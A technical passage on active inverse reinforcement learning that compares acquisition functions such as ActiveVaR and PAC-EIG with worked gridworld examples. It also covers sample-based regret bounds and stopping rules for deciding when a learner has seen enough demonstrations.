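If a method picks the better of two actions with probability at least 0.95, whichever action is better, then the distributions of its final choice under the two rewards have a KL divergence of at least $0.9\ln 19 = 2.65$ nats. In the two-action problem, each answer from the expert supplies 0.462 nats, and processing the answers cannot add more. Any such method therefore needs at least $2.65/0.462 = 5.7$ queries on average, and the Bayesian stopping rule needed 5.9. For 100 independent copies of the problem, the same argument gives at least 574 queries, a third of the 1,730 that the learner needed. Nearly all of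 the excess in the theorem's figure of 5.6 million therefore comes from the proof.

The difference between passive and active learning is also real, because an active learner can ask directly about the square behind the three slips, which a passive learner sees about once in 300 trajectories.

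## Choosing which demonstrations to ask for

An active learner usually picks its next question by scoring every state it could ask about with an acquisition function, then asking the expert about the state with the highest score. After each answer, it scores all the states again. Scoring takes little extra computation. On the 10×10 grid of Bajgar and colleagues, it added almost nothing to the five minutes of posterior sampling per query.

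### Six scores for two states

Suppose that $\beta = 2$ and the learner can ask for a demonstration in either of two states, each with two actions, after which the episode ends. In the settled state, the learner knows which action is better, but not whether its reward is higher by 0.1 or by 2, which are equally likely. In the open state, each action independently has a reward of 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the actions tie with probability 0.82 and each is better by 1 with probability 0.09. Only a demonstration in the open state can improve the apprentice policy, because the learner already knows the better action in the settled state.

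| Acquisition function | Score of state $s$ | Settled | Open | Learner asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | $H(\Pi_s \mid D)$ | 0.69 | 0.60 | Settled |
| Generalized binary search | $1 - \max_a P(a \text{ is optimal in } s \mid D)$ | 0 | 0.09 | Open |
| ActiveVaR | 95% quantile of $V^*_r(s) - V^\pi_r(s)$ | 0 | 1 | Open |
| Action entropy | $H(A_s \mid D)$ | 0.54 | 0.69 | Open |
| Reward information gain | $I(A_s; r \mid D)$ | 0.155 | 0.059 | Settled |
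| PAC-EIG | $I(A_s; E \mid D)$ | 0 | 0.032 | Open |

Here $A_s$ is the action the expert would take in state $s$, and $\Pi_s$ is the list of the expert's probabilities for each action in that state. $E$ measures how wrong the apprentice's actions are.

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced active inverse reinforcement learning with the policy-entropy score, which measures uncertainty about the expert's exact action probabilities. In the settled state, the expert picks the better action with probability either 0.55 or 0.98. Both values are equally likely given the data, so the entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats. The learner therefore requests a demonstration in that state, even though the better action there is already known.

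The example adapts one by Bajgar and colleagues, in which the lead in the settled state is 4 or 6 and the expert picks the better action at least 99.9% of the time in both cases. In practice the method sorts probabilities into ten buckets, and both of these probabilities fall into the same bucket, so it avoids the mistake. Leads of 0.1 and 2 give probabilities in different buckets, so the method still makes the mistake.

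In generalized binary search, the method of Melo and Lopes, the learner asks about the state where it is least sure which action is best. This works for the pair above, but it ignores how much value a wrong action would lose. Suppose that two actions in one state differ in value by 0.001 and the learner has no idea which is better, while in another state the apprentice's action has a 10% chance of losing 100. The learner asks about the first state first, though the choice there hardly matters. Melo and Lopes assume an expert who errs at a fixed rate, so the learner would move on after a few answers. But a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 1$ picks the better action only 50.025% of the time, and the learner would need about 3.5 million answers to become 90% sure which action is better.

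Reward-EIG is the expected information gain about the reward itself. Bajgar and colleagues propose it for studies that aim to learn the reward, such as what motivates a mouse in a maze. The settled state is the right choice for such studies because a demonstration there helps distinguish a lead of 0.1 from a lead of 2. That distinction doesn't help an apprentice that only has to act well.

### The jail state

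A trajectory-based version of action entropy, by Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023), adds up the entropy of the predicted actions along the path the expert would probably take:

$$\alpha(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\sum_{s_t \in \tau} H(A_{s_t} \mid D)\right].$$

Bajgar and colleagues tested this score on a 6×6 grid with a "jail" square that the agent can never leave. All five actions have the same effect there, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks each with probability 0.2. The expert's action entropy is therefore $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats per step, the maximum for five actions, and the steps never end. In every run, all of the learner's queries were for demonstrations from the jail, and it learned nothing useful.

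Expected information gain avoids this by subtracting the randomness that would remain if the learner knew the reward:

$$I(A_s; r \mid D) = H(A_s \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\left[H(A_s \mid r)\right].$$

In the jail this is $1.61 - 1.61 = 0$. In the earlier two-action problem, where the expert chooses correctly with probability 0.731, it is $0.693 - 0.582 = 0.111$ nats, even though the action entropy is less than half the jail's. The same failure occurs with queries about single actions. If the learner may ask about terminal states, where actions have no effect, it will always favour them when it chooses by action entropy.

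### Where ActiveVaR asks too early

ActiveVaR, the method in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018), samples rewards from the posterior and plans a policy for the most probable one. It then computes a quantile of that policy's regret from each candidate starting state and asks the expert for an action in the state where the quantile is highest.

One of the paper's examples is a grid with coloured squares whose rewards are unknown. ActiveVaR and policy entropy choose the same first query, a state beside a blue square. Policy entropy then picks another state beside a blue square, but ActiveVaR picks one beside a yellow square. Every route from the right-hand side of the grid crosses blue, so knowing more about blue could not change the policy there.

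ActiveVaR's weakness is that high regret from a state can come from a decision later in the path. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with two states. In the first, one action gives a reward of +2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. There, one action gives +10 and the other −10, and the episode ends. The learner knows the possible rewards but not which action gives which, and all four combinations are equally likely.

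A wrong action adds 4 to the regret in the first state and 20 in the second. The 90% regret quantile is $4 + 20\gamma$ from the first state, because both actions may be wrong, and 20 from the second. ActiveVaR therefore selects the first state when $4 + 20\gamma > 20$, or $\gamma > 0.8$. Bajgar and colleagues give the scores as $2 + 10\gamma$ and 10, which are the mean regrets, but the threshold is the same.

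If episodes are equally likely to start in either state, the initial expected regret is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 10\gamma) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = 6 + 5\gamma,$$

and not the $6 + 10\gamma$ in the paper. The table assumes that one answer reveals the better action.

| Query | Expected regret afterwards | With $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 + 5\gamma$ | 10.5 |
| First state | $5 + 5\gamma$ | 9.5 |
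| Second state | 1 | 1.0 |

Asking about the second state removes almost all the regret. It leaves a regret of either 0 or 2, averaged over the starting states, so the policy meets the PAC condition for any tolerance of at least 2. (The paper gives 1.)

In this case, the mistake delays the right query by only one step. After the answer about the first state, that state's quantile drops to 18, below the second state's 20, so ActiveVaR queries the second state next.

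In a different arrangement, ActiveVaR can request the same demonstration forever. Suppose that every action in a hallway leads to one of two rooms at random, and that in each room the apprentice's action independently has a 4% chance of losing 20. The 95% regret quantile is 0 in both rooms, because the chance of a loss in each is below 5%. From the hallway, the chance that the apprentice is wrong in at least one room is 7.8%, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the quantile is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. ActiveVaR therefore requests a demonstration in the hallway, where the expert chooses at random under every reward, so the posterior does not change and ActiveVaR repeats the request. Choosing the state with the highest mean regret would avoid this, since mean regret is 0.8 in each room and 0.72 in the hallway. Requesting whole trajectories would also avoid it, because the expert would then act in one of the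 rooms too.

### Information about the apprentice's mistakes

The most direct score would be the expected regret after the next answer. To compute it, the learner has to update the posterior and plan again for every possible answer to every query. On a grid with 100 states and five actions, that means 500 posteriors. At five minutes each, choosing one query would take 42 hours. Reweighting the existing samples by the likelihood of each answer would be much faster for single actions, though it gets less reliable for long trajectories. Cohn, Durfee and Singh proposed a similar method, expected myopic gain, in 2011. When Melo and Lopes tested it on problems with ten states, it performed about as well as generalized binary search but took many times longer, and they left it out of their larger tests.

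Another idea is to seek information about the apprentice's total regret. Bajgar and colleagues reject this because of the three-action example from the section on policy rules. There, an apprentice that takes the safe action, action 0, has a regret of exactly 50 under both rewards, so no answer can tell the learner anything about that regret. The score is therefore zero and the learner never asks, even though the apprentice is certainly choosing the wrong action.

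PAC-EIG, their own acquisition function, instead compares the apprentice's action with each alternative separately. In the three-action example, action 1 is either 50 better than action 0 or 100 worse, and the expert's answer helps determine which. With $\beta = 0.01$, one answer provides 0.146 of the 0.693 nats needed.

For each state $s$ and alternative action $a$, PAC-EIG uses $E_{s,a}$, the three-valued variable from the convergence proof. The apprentice's action is correct if $a$ is no better, approximately correct if $a$ is better by less than $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$, and not correct otherwise. The learner asks about the state where the expert's answer is expected to give the most information about all these variables together. The convergence proof relies on the middle class to separate experts whose behaviour differs by a guaranteed amount, although two classes, acceptable and unacceptable,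 would match the PAC condition more closely. More than three classes would describe the regret more finely but would require more posterior samples to fill them. With four alternative actions, one state has up to 81 combinations with three classes and 10,000 with ten.

### Computing PAC-EIG

Suppose a state has two actions, left and right, with $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 1$, so the threshold is 0.1. The learner draws five samples of the Q-values from its posterior. Left is the better action in three of them, so the apprentice goes left.

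| Sample | $Q^*(\text{right}) - Q^*(\text{left})$ | Class of the apprentice's action | Probability that the expert goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | Correct | 0.05 |
| 2 | −2 | Correct | 0.12 |
| 3 | −1 | Correct | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.05 | Approximately correct | 0.51 |
| 5 | 2 | Not correct | 0.88 |

The learner averages the last column within each class to get the probability that the expert goes right. This probability is 0.145 if the apprentice is correct, 0.512 if it is approximately correct and 0.881 if it is not correct. The average over all five samples is 0.366.

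Next, the learner simulates an expert for each sample and records how much more probable the simulated action is under that sample's class than under the overall average. If the expert from sample 5 goes right, the log ratio is $\ln(0.881/0.366) = 0.88$. If the expert from sample 1 goes right by mistake, it is $\ln(0.145/0.366) = -0.92$. The score is the average log ratio:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln \frac{p(\tau_i \mid E_i)}{p(\tau_i)},$$

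where $M$ is the number of samples, $\tau_i$ the simulated demonstration and $E_i$ the class. With a single action, the learner can average over both possible answers exactly, which gives 0.197 nats. The information about the Q-values themselves is slightly higher, at 0.217 nats. The difference of 0.02 would only help the learner tell the first three samples apart, and the apprentice does the same thing under all of them.

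For whole trajectories, Bajgar and colleagues multiply the class averages at each step. This is an approximation, because the same reward governs the expert's actions throughout. Suppose a class contains two samples. In each of two successive states, the expert goes right with probability 0.9 under one sample and 0.1 under the other. Multiplying the averages gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for going right twice, but the true probability is $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41$.

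The formula also needs many samples with the same combination of classes. On a grid with 100 states and five actions, $E$ has 400 components, but the experiments used about 500 samples. If every sample has its own combination, knowing $E$ is the same as knowing the sample, and the PAC-EIG estimate equals the Reward-EIG estimate. A learner can avoid this by scoring the components one at a time. The convergence guarantee would still hold, since its proof shows that a single component contains enough information.

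### Weighting states by how often the apprentice visits them

Plain PAC-EIG gives a mistake in a rarely visited state the same weight as a mistake at the start. The weighted form multiplies each immediate regret by $\nu(s)$, the expected discounted number of visits the apprentice makes to state $s$, before sorting it into a class. If the immediate regret is 5 in a state with $\nu(s) = 0.001$, the weighted regret is 0.005, which is below the 0.01 threshold used in the experiments, so the learner has less reason to ask about that state.

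The weighted losses add up to the total regret, but Bajgar and colleagues keep the threshold at $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$, which is no longer strict enough to guarantee a total below $\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 100 equally visited states, each state has $\nu(s) = 0.1$ and the threshold is 0.01. An immediate regret of 0.099 in every state gives weighted losses of 0.0099, all below the threshold, but a total regret of 0.99, nearly ten times $\epsilon$. A threshold of $\epsilon/|S| = 0.001$ would be safe. The learner can still use the original threshold to choose queries if it checks the regret quantile separately before it stops.

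### Results on gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared the scores on three kinds of gridworld, with 16 random seeds for each and up to 150 queries per run. In all three, the agent made a random move 10% of the time.

| | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown rewards | 3 terrain penalties | 64 | 100 |
| Rationality coefficient $\beta$ | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Expert's answer | Whole trajectory | One action, or up to five steps | One action |
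| Starting states | – | All, equally likely | Two |
| Lowest regret | Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG | Reward-EIG, PAC-EIG and ActiveVaR | Weighted PAC-EIG |

On the 6×6 grid, where action entropy stayed in jail, Reward-EIG found an optimal policy within ten trajectories, just as PAC-EIG did.

The weighted form had a clear advantage on the 10×10 grid, reaching zero regret by the 50th query. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR learned about the reward comparably well but left more regret. Plain PAC-EIG performed about as well as those two, so Bajgar and colleagues credit the weighting for the advantage. With only two starting states, much of the grid hardly matters to the apprentice. ActiveVaR might also improve if it used immediate regret weighted by visits, but they did not test this.

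On the 8×8 grid, where episodes could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the newer methods when each answer was a single action. Reward-EIG reduced regret about as well as PAC-EIG, which suggests that learning the reward and learning to act are nearly the same task when every state matters. Action entropy improved little after about 50 queries because it kept querying states where several actions were similarly good.

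The ActiveVaR experiments also suggest that the choice of query matters more when few states are informative. On 8×8 grids with 48 features, Brown and colleagues found that ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than policy entropy or random queries. When the robot instead showed the human an eight-step trajectory to divide into good and bad segments, ActiveVaR was only slightly better than choosing starting states at random. They attribute the small difference to the dense features, which make almost any query informative. On a grid where few states were informative, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case regret below 0.01.

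Cui and Niekum had developed ARC, a method for the same kind of feedback that maximises information gain about the reward. ARC reduced regret more per query than ActiveVaR, but it took 866 seconds to choose each query, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds. The better method therefore depends on whether human time or computing time is scarcer, though a person working with a robot is unlikely to wait 14 minutes between questions.

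Brown and colleagues also simulated teaching a robot to place a vase in the centre of a table, or a spoon in a bowl. The robot generated 50 random table layouts and asked for a demonstration on the one with the highest 95% quantile of placement error. Over 100 trials, this led to smaller errors than choosing layouts at random.

Melo and Lopes tested generalized binary search on much larger problems, with an expert who was right 90% of the time. In a driving simulator with 16,875 states, the learner identified the right reward after about ten answers. In a maze with 900 states, it needed about 20, probably because the maze's only reward is at the goal and many candidate rewards lead to similar behaviour. The learner needed few answers because it chose from a list of 500 rewards that always included the true one. Identifying one of 500 equally likely rewards takes 6.2 nats of information, and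 an answer with five options can provide up to 1.6 nats.

### An older guarantee for noisy experts

The bound of Melo and Lopes, $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\kappa}$ queries for $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidates and an error probability of $\kappa$, depends on the rate

$$\lambda = q\,\min\left\{\frac{1-c^*}{2}, \frac{1}{4}\right\}.$$

The number $c^*$ is lower when the available queries split the candidates more evenly, and $q$ depends on the expert's noise. With two actions, an expert who errs at rate $e$ and a learner who assumes an error rate of $\hat e$,

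$$q = (1 - 2\hat e)\left(\frac{1-e}{1-\hat e} - \frac{e}{\hat e}\right).$$

If the expert errs 10% of the time and the learner assumes it errs 25% of the time, then $q = 0.5 \times (1.2 - 0.4) = 0.4$. If $c^*$ is at most 0.5, then $\lambda = 0.1$, and 92 queries are enough for 500 candidates and $\kappa = 0.05$.

The theorem applies only if the learner overestimates the noise. If it assumes the correct rate of 10%, then $q = 0$ and the bound is infinite, although Melo and Lopes used the correct rate in their experiments. The proof tracks the average odds against the true candidate, and under exact Bayesian updating a few very misleading runs can keep that average from falling. Assuming a rate of 25% reduces the weight of each answer from 9:1 to its square root, 3:1. The same square root gave a shrinking bound in the section on priors.

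To compare the older theorem with the bound for PAC-EIG, take 100 states, two actions, 500 equally likely candidates and an expert with $\beta = 4$. Suppose the best action's Q-value is at least 0.01 higher than the other's in every state, so the expert errs up to 49% of the time. The older theorem then gives a bound of about 184,000 queries. For $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the PAC-EIG bound is 129 million queries on average.

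The older bound is 700 times lower here, but it does not include a tolerance. If the best action in a single state leads by only 0.001, the bound rises a hundredfold to 18 million, even if a wrong choice there hardly matters. If two actions tie, the theorem does not apply, and Melo and Lopes's extension to ties can have $c^* = 1$, which makes the bound infinite. The PAC-EIG bound depends on the tolerance instead of the smallest lead, so near-ties do not raise it.

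The PAC-EIG bound seems to be the first bound on the number of queries a learner needs to meet a PAC condition on regret when the expert is Boltzmann-rational, although Melo and Lopes's theorem came 12 years earlier.

### Exploring an unknown environment

All these methods assume that the learner knows the dynamics and can ask about any state immediately. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) introduces AceIRL, an algorithm that needs neither assumption. The learner starts each episode in the same state and has to travel to a state before it can see what the expert would do there. It uses confidence intervals for the reward instead of a prior, and these shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits.

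A greedy version of AceIRL explores wherever its error bound is currently largest. The full version predicts how much each exploration policy would reduce the error, and considers only errors that affect policies that might still be optimal. This takes a convex optimisation in every round. Lindner and colleagues prove that both versions need at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^5 R_{\max}^2 |S||A|}{\epsilon^2}$$

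samples, ignoring logarithms, where $H$ is the length of an episode, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward and $\epsilon$ the allowed error in any action's value. For $H = 10$, 100 states, five actions, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is 5 billion samples before constants. Uniform sampling from a simulator has the same worst-case rate, so having to travel does not worsen it. The full version also has a second bound, which is lower when the best actions lead by a wide margin.

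In one test environment, four paths with unknown transition probabilities lead away from the start, and only one has a reward at its end. The table shows the number of samples each method needed, averaged over 50 runs, to bring regret below 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Method | Samples |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling from a simulator | 1,900 |
| AceIRL, full version | 10,780 |
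| Random exploration | 17,840 |
| AceIRL, greedy version | 24,180 |

The greedy version did worse than random exploration because, like action entropy, it targets uncertainty without accounting for how much a visit would reduce it or whether reducing it would matter. The full version's advantage also depends on frequent replanning. These figures come from updating the exploration policy every 50 episodes. With updates every 200 episodes, the full version needed 16,160 samples, not much better than random exploration.

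## Computing a regret bound and deciding when to stop

The learner uses an acquisition function to choose its next question, but it also has to decide when to stop asking. Under the PAC condition, it can stop once the regret quantile of its policy is no larger than the tolerance. The learner can't compute that quantile exactly for a realistic reward posterior, so it estimates the quantile from samples and allows for sampling error.

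### An upper bound from sorted samples

Brown and Niekum give the standard procedure. The learner draws $N$ rewards from the posterior, computes its policy's regret under each, and sorts the regrets so that $Y_1 \le Y_2 \le \dots \le Y_N$. The sampler has already found the optimal values to compute the likelihood, so the only extra work is evaluating the policy once per reward.

The obvious estimate of the 95% quantile is the value 95% of the way up the list. That estimate is too low about half the time, so the learner goes a little further up. To see how far, let $\nu$ be the true quantile. Each sample falls below $\nu$ with probability $1-\delta$, so the number of samples below it follows a binomial distribution. The $k$th value is at least $\nu$ exactly when no more than $k-1$ samples fall below $\nu$, and therefore

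$$P(\nu \le Y_k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{N}{i}(1-\delta)^i\,\delta^{N-i}.$$

The learner uses the smallest $k$ for which this probability is at least $1-\kappa$. This works for any regret distribution. Ties, such as many samples with exactly zero regret, only make the bound more conservative. Statisticians call $Y_k$ a tolerance limit, and *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) credits the method to Wilks in 1941.

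Brown and Niekum replace the binomial distribution with a normal one that has the same mean and variance, which gives

$$k = \left\lceil N(1-\delta) + z_{1-\kappa}\sqrt{N\delta(1-\delta)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil,$$

where $z_{1-\kappa}$ is the standard normal quantile, 1.645 for $\kappa = 0.05$. In their gridworld experiments the sampler runs for 10,000 steps. They discard the first 100 and keep every 20th step after that, which leaves 495 samples. For the 95% quantile, $470.25 + 1.645 \times 4.85 - 0.5 = 477.7$, so the bound is the 478th value.

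This is one place too low. The sum in their paper runs up to $k$ instead of $k-1$, which flips the sign of the $1/2$ term. Under the exact formula, the 478th value is at least the true quantile with probability 93.8%, and the 479th with probability 96.2%. Trinh and colleagues stop the sum at $k-1$, but their pseudocode still uses the older index.

One place hardly matters with 495 samples, but the approximation is misleading when samples are few. With 30 samples the formula selects the 30th value, and the largest of 30 samples reaches the 95% quantile only 79% of the time. In fact no valid bound exists with so few. Even the largest sample falls short of the quantile with probability $(1-\delta)^N$, so the learner needs

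$$N \ge \frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1-\delta)},$$

which is 59 independent samples for $\delta = \kappa = 0.05$. A table in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the same figure, along with 299 for a 99% quantile.

A bound from exactly 59 samples is valid but varies widely from run to run. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) reports a simulation of 1,000 sets of 59 samples, in which the largest value exceeded the true 95% quantile in about 940 sets, close to the expected 952. In nine runs out of ten, the largest of 59 samples lies between the 95th and 99.9th percentiles of the distribution, while the 479th smallest of 495 lies between about the 95th and 98th. More samples therefore make the bound steadier and, on average, lower, so the learner can stop after fewer demonstrations.

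The learner can simplify the procedure by counting the samples with a regret above $\epsilon$. The 479th of the 495 values is within the tolerance exactly when that count is at most 16.

### Samples from a Markov chain

The binomial formula assumes independent samples, but successive rewards in a Markov chain are correlated. If one reward gives a regret in the tail, the next probably does too, so the chain can stay in the tail or outside it for many steps.

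Doss, Flegal and colleagues (2012), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles*, work out the effect for long chains. The error depends on the autocorrelation of a yes-or-no variable that records whether each sample lies below the quantile. If $\rho_t$ is the correlation between values of this variable $t$ samples apart, the chain is worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{t \ge 1} \rho_t}$$

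independent samples.

Suppose that $\rho_t = 0.6^t$. The sum is 1.5, so the 495 samples are equivalent to only 124 independent ones, and the standard deviation in the index formula doubles. The 479th value then reaches the true quantile with a probability of about 80%, not 96%, and the learner should use the 487th. With fewer than about 236 samples, the chain would give no valid bound.

Rigorous bounds on this kind of error exist, but they are loose. In one example, Doss and colleagues wanted to estimate a median to within 0.1 with probability of about 0.9. One of their theorems guarantees this after 400,000 steps, and a sharper one after 4,700. In 500 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, the estimate was off by more than 0.1 in only nine.

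Software usually reports the effective sample size for estimating a mean. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) finds that the effective sample size is often lower for tail quantiles, and recommends computing it separately for them. The paper also gives an error interval for estimated quantiles, which allows for correlation between samples. This interval describes the error well but is not quite a safe bound. For 495 independent samples, the upper end of the 90% interval is the 477th value, two places below the exact answer.

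No choice of index helps if the chain never visits some of the plausible rewards, which is a real risk because the reward posterior can have several separate peaks. In the 3×3 gridworld, for example, the goal's reward could be positive or mildly negative. Suppose the rewards under which the apprentice has high regret form a separate peak with posterior probability 0.1. A chain that never reaches that peak will give a low regret quantile, and running it for longer may not reveal the problem.

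Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains from widely spread starting points and comparing them with $\hat R$, the square root of the ratio between the variance estimated from all chains together and the average variance within a chain. It should be close to 1. In one simulation, they gave one of four chains a third of the variance of the others, so it failed to explore the tails. The traditional $\hat R$ stayed well below the usual warning threshold of 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. Their version, which uses ranks and also distances from the median, detected the problem. They advise using the samples only if $\hat R$ is below 1.01 and the effective sample size is above 400.

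### The worst case from feature counts

A simpler bound needs no posterior. Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of features whose absolute weights sum to 1. The expert's return minus the apprentice's is then $w \cdot \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their discounted feature counts. For any allowed weights,

$$w \cdot \Delta \le \sum_i |w_i|\,|\Delta_i| \le \max_i |\Delta_i|.$$

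An adversary achieves this maximum by putting all the weight on the feature whose counts differ most. The worst-case loss is therefore the largest gap in feature counts, which never exceeds the Euclidean distance $\sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$ that Abbeel and Ng used.

The gap is a safe bound on regret only under two conditions. The expert must be optimal, because the gap compares the apprentice with the expert. If the expert has a regret of 2, the apprentice's regret may be 2 higher than the bound. The learner must also know the expert's feature counts accurately. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 28,800 trajectories are enough to estimate every count to within 0.1 with eight features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.05$.

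In practice the bound is so loose that it tends to hold even when the counts are rough. Suppose an expert splits its time equally between two lanes and never crashes, so its discounted counts are 5 for each lane and 0 for collisions. An apprentice that never crashes but always keeps right has counts of 0, 10 and 0, which gives a bound of 5. An apprentice that changes lanes like the expert but has a collision count of 2 gets a bound of 2. For this reason, the worst-case bound ranked the only safe driver last in Brown and Niekum's simulator.

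Random variation in the demonstrations also inflates the bound. An apprentice that perfectly copies an optimal expert has no regret, but its expected counts still differ from the counts in a single noisy trajectory.

### Results on random grids

Brown and Niekum tested the sampled bound on 200 random 9×9 grids. Each cell had one of eight features, the agent moved in the intended direction 70% of the time, and episodes could start in any of nine cells. The researchers drew the true reward weights from the same uniform distribution as the prior, then planned with those weights to produce optimal demonstrations. Each demonstration was a trajectory of 100 actions. Demonstrations cycled through the starting cells, so nine covered each starting cell once.

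The table gives the average bounds for policies from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The last two rows give Syed and Schapire's bound, first as printed and then as recomputed below.

| Bound on regret | 1 trajectory | 5 trajectories | 9 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 0.937 | 0.253 | 0.133 |
| 99% quantile | 1.143 | 0.294 | 0.154 |
| Syed and Schapire, printed | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |
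| Syed and Schapire, recomputed | 101.9 | 45.6 | 34.0 |

The bound on the 95% quantile was at least as high as the true regret 98% of the time, better than the 90% guaranteed by $\delta = \kappa = 0.05$. The bound on the 99% quantile was never below the true regret.

Both sampled bounds fall almost in proportion to the number of demonstrations. If the trend continued, the 95% bound would reach 0.1 after about 12 trajectories, or 1,200 expert actions on 81 cells. This is a rough extrapolation for a perfect expert, but it is far more useful than the roughly one million trajectories that Syed and Schapire's formula requires for the same tolerance.

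The procedure works for any policy, good or bad. To test this, Brown and Niekum took the optimal policy and replaced its action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, only the 99% quantile bound stayed reliable as the number of errors grew. With nine demonstrations, the bounds held more than 95% of the time, even for policies that were wrong in over three quarters of the cells.

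### The figure of 23,146

Brown and Niekum report that their method reached a bound of 0.937 with one demonstration, and that Syed and Schapire's bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to match it. However, with the stated values (eight features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.05$) and $\epsilon' = 0.937/3$, Syed and Schapire's formula gives about 11,800 trajectories, about half the reported number.

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\kappa = 0.95$, the formula reproduces all three printed bounds and comes within a few demonstrations of the printed 23,146. The row may use the confidence level where the formula needs the failure probability, and a discount factor from another experiment. If the grids did use a discount factor of 0.95, the correct number of demonstrations with $\kappa = 0.05$ would be about 47,300.

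The older bound of 101.9 is still uninformative, because no policy can have a regret above 10 with these features and $\gamma = 0.9$. The formula gives a bound below 10 only after 104 trajectories.

### When a robot has seen enough

A learner can use a regret bound to decide when to stop by recomputing it after each demonstration and comparing it with the tolerance $\epsilon$. Brown and colleagues introduced the first version of this rule in ActiveVaR, which lets the robot stop when the largest regret quantile across starting states falls below $\epsilon$.

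That isn't always stricter than a limit on the average over starting states. Suppose episodes start with equal probability in either of the two rooms from the hallway example, where the apprentice has a 4% chance of losing 20 in each. With a tolerance of 5 and $\delta = 0.05$, both quantiles are zero, so the robot stops. But there is a 7.8% chance of an error in at least one room, which would raise the average regret to 10 or more, so the policy fails the PAC condition.

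Trinh and colleagues apply the bound to the policy's overall regret, normalised by the gap between the best policy and a random one. They tested the rule with $\delta = 0.05$ and thresholds from 10% to 50% of that gap. The apprentice followed the best policy for the most probable reward. In a gridworld and a driving task, each demonstration was one optimal action in a randomly chosen state. In two continuous tasks, landing a spacecraft and steering around lava, each demonstration was a whole trajectory.

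Two stopping rules from ordinary machine learning served as baselines for the regret-based rule. The convergence rule stops when the policy has not changed for a set number of demonstrations. The held-out rule sets aside one demonstration in every few and stops when the policy agrees with all those set aside. Neither rule measures regret. In the 3×3 gridworld, an expert who kept demonstrating the last move of the detour would satisfy the convergence rule without revealing anything about the hazard.

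Trinh and colleagues scored each rule with

$$F_1 = \frac{TP}{TP + \frac{1}{2}(FP + FN)},$$

where $TP$ counts correct stops, $FP$ counts stops at which the true regret was still above the threshold, and $FN$ counts failures to stop when it was already below. In the gridworld and driving tasks the regret rule scored close to 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The convergence rule needed fewer still, with a median difference of 12%, but made many more mistakes. In the continuous tasks the regret rule needed the fewest demonstrations.

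The $F_1$ score penalizes stopping too early and stopping too late equally. Ninety correct stops and ten premature ones give a score of 0.947, and so do ninety correct stops and ten late ones. For a robot that lifts patients, stopping too early is worse, because the robot could be deployed before it has learned to lift safely.

Trinh and colleagues also list how many demonstrations the feature-matching bounds need to reach the same thresholds. For a threshold of 0.1, Abbeel and Ng's bound needs 1.6 million and Syed and Schapire's needs 3.7 million. This comparison mixes units, because the formulas take regret in units of reward and the thresholds are fractions. If the best policy earns 5 more than a random one, a normalised regret of 0.1 is 0.5 in units of reward, and Abbeel and Ng's bound needs about 65,000 demonstrations, still far more than the regret rule.

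### Improvement over a baseline

Sometimes a robot already has a safe default policy, and the question is whether the new policy is better by a worthwhile margin. For this case Trinh and colleagues use the relative improvement,

$$\frac{V_r^{\pi} - V_r^{\text{base}}}{V_r^{\text{base}}}.$$

If the baseline returns 8 and the apprentice 10, the improvement is 25%. The robot now needs a lower bound on a low quantile, so it counts up from the smallest value in the sorted list. With 495 samples, it takes the 17th smallest value and stops when that value exceeds the required improvement.

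The formula gives the wrong sign when the baseline's return is negative, as it is in any task made up of penalties. If the baseline returns −8 and the apprentice −6, the apprentice is better, but the formula gives −25%. Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline's return fixes the sign. The percentage is still meaningless when the baseline's return is near zero, so a bound on the difference in return is safer.

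In simulation, the $F_1$ score in the gridworld and driving tasks fell from 1.00 to 0.95 as the required improvement rose from 20% to 60%, while in the continuous tasks it stayed at 0.99. Most of the added errors came from robots that had already improved enough but kept requesting demonstrations. This stopping rule can be much easier to satisfy than a limit on regret, since a policy may be far from optimal and still clearly better than a poor default.

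A related test applies when the expert's goal is known and the learner has to infer a constraint, such as a speed limit. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the learner finds a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with the desired confidence, then checks whether the best policy under that constraint earns enough reward. Too few demonstrations make the constraint stricter than necessary, so if the reward is too low, the learner collects more expert trajectories, which allow it to loosen the constraint without losing confidence.

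### Demonstrations from people

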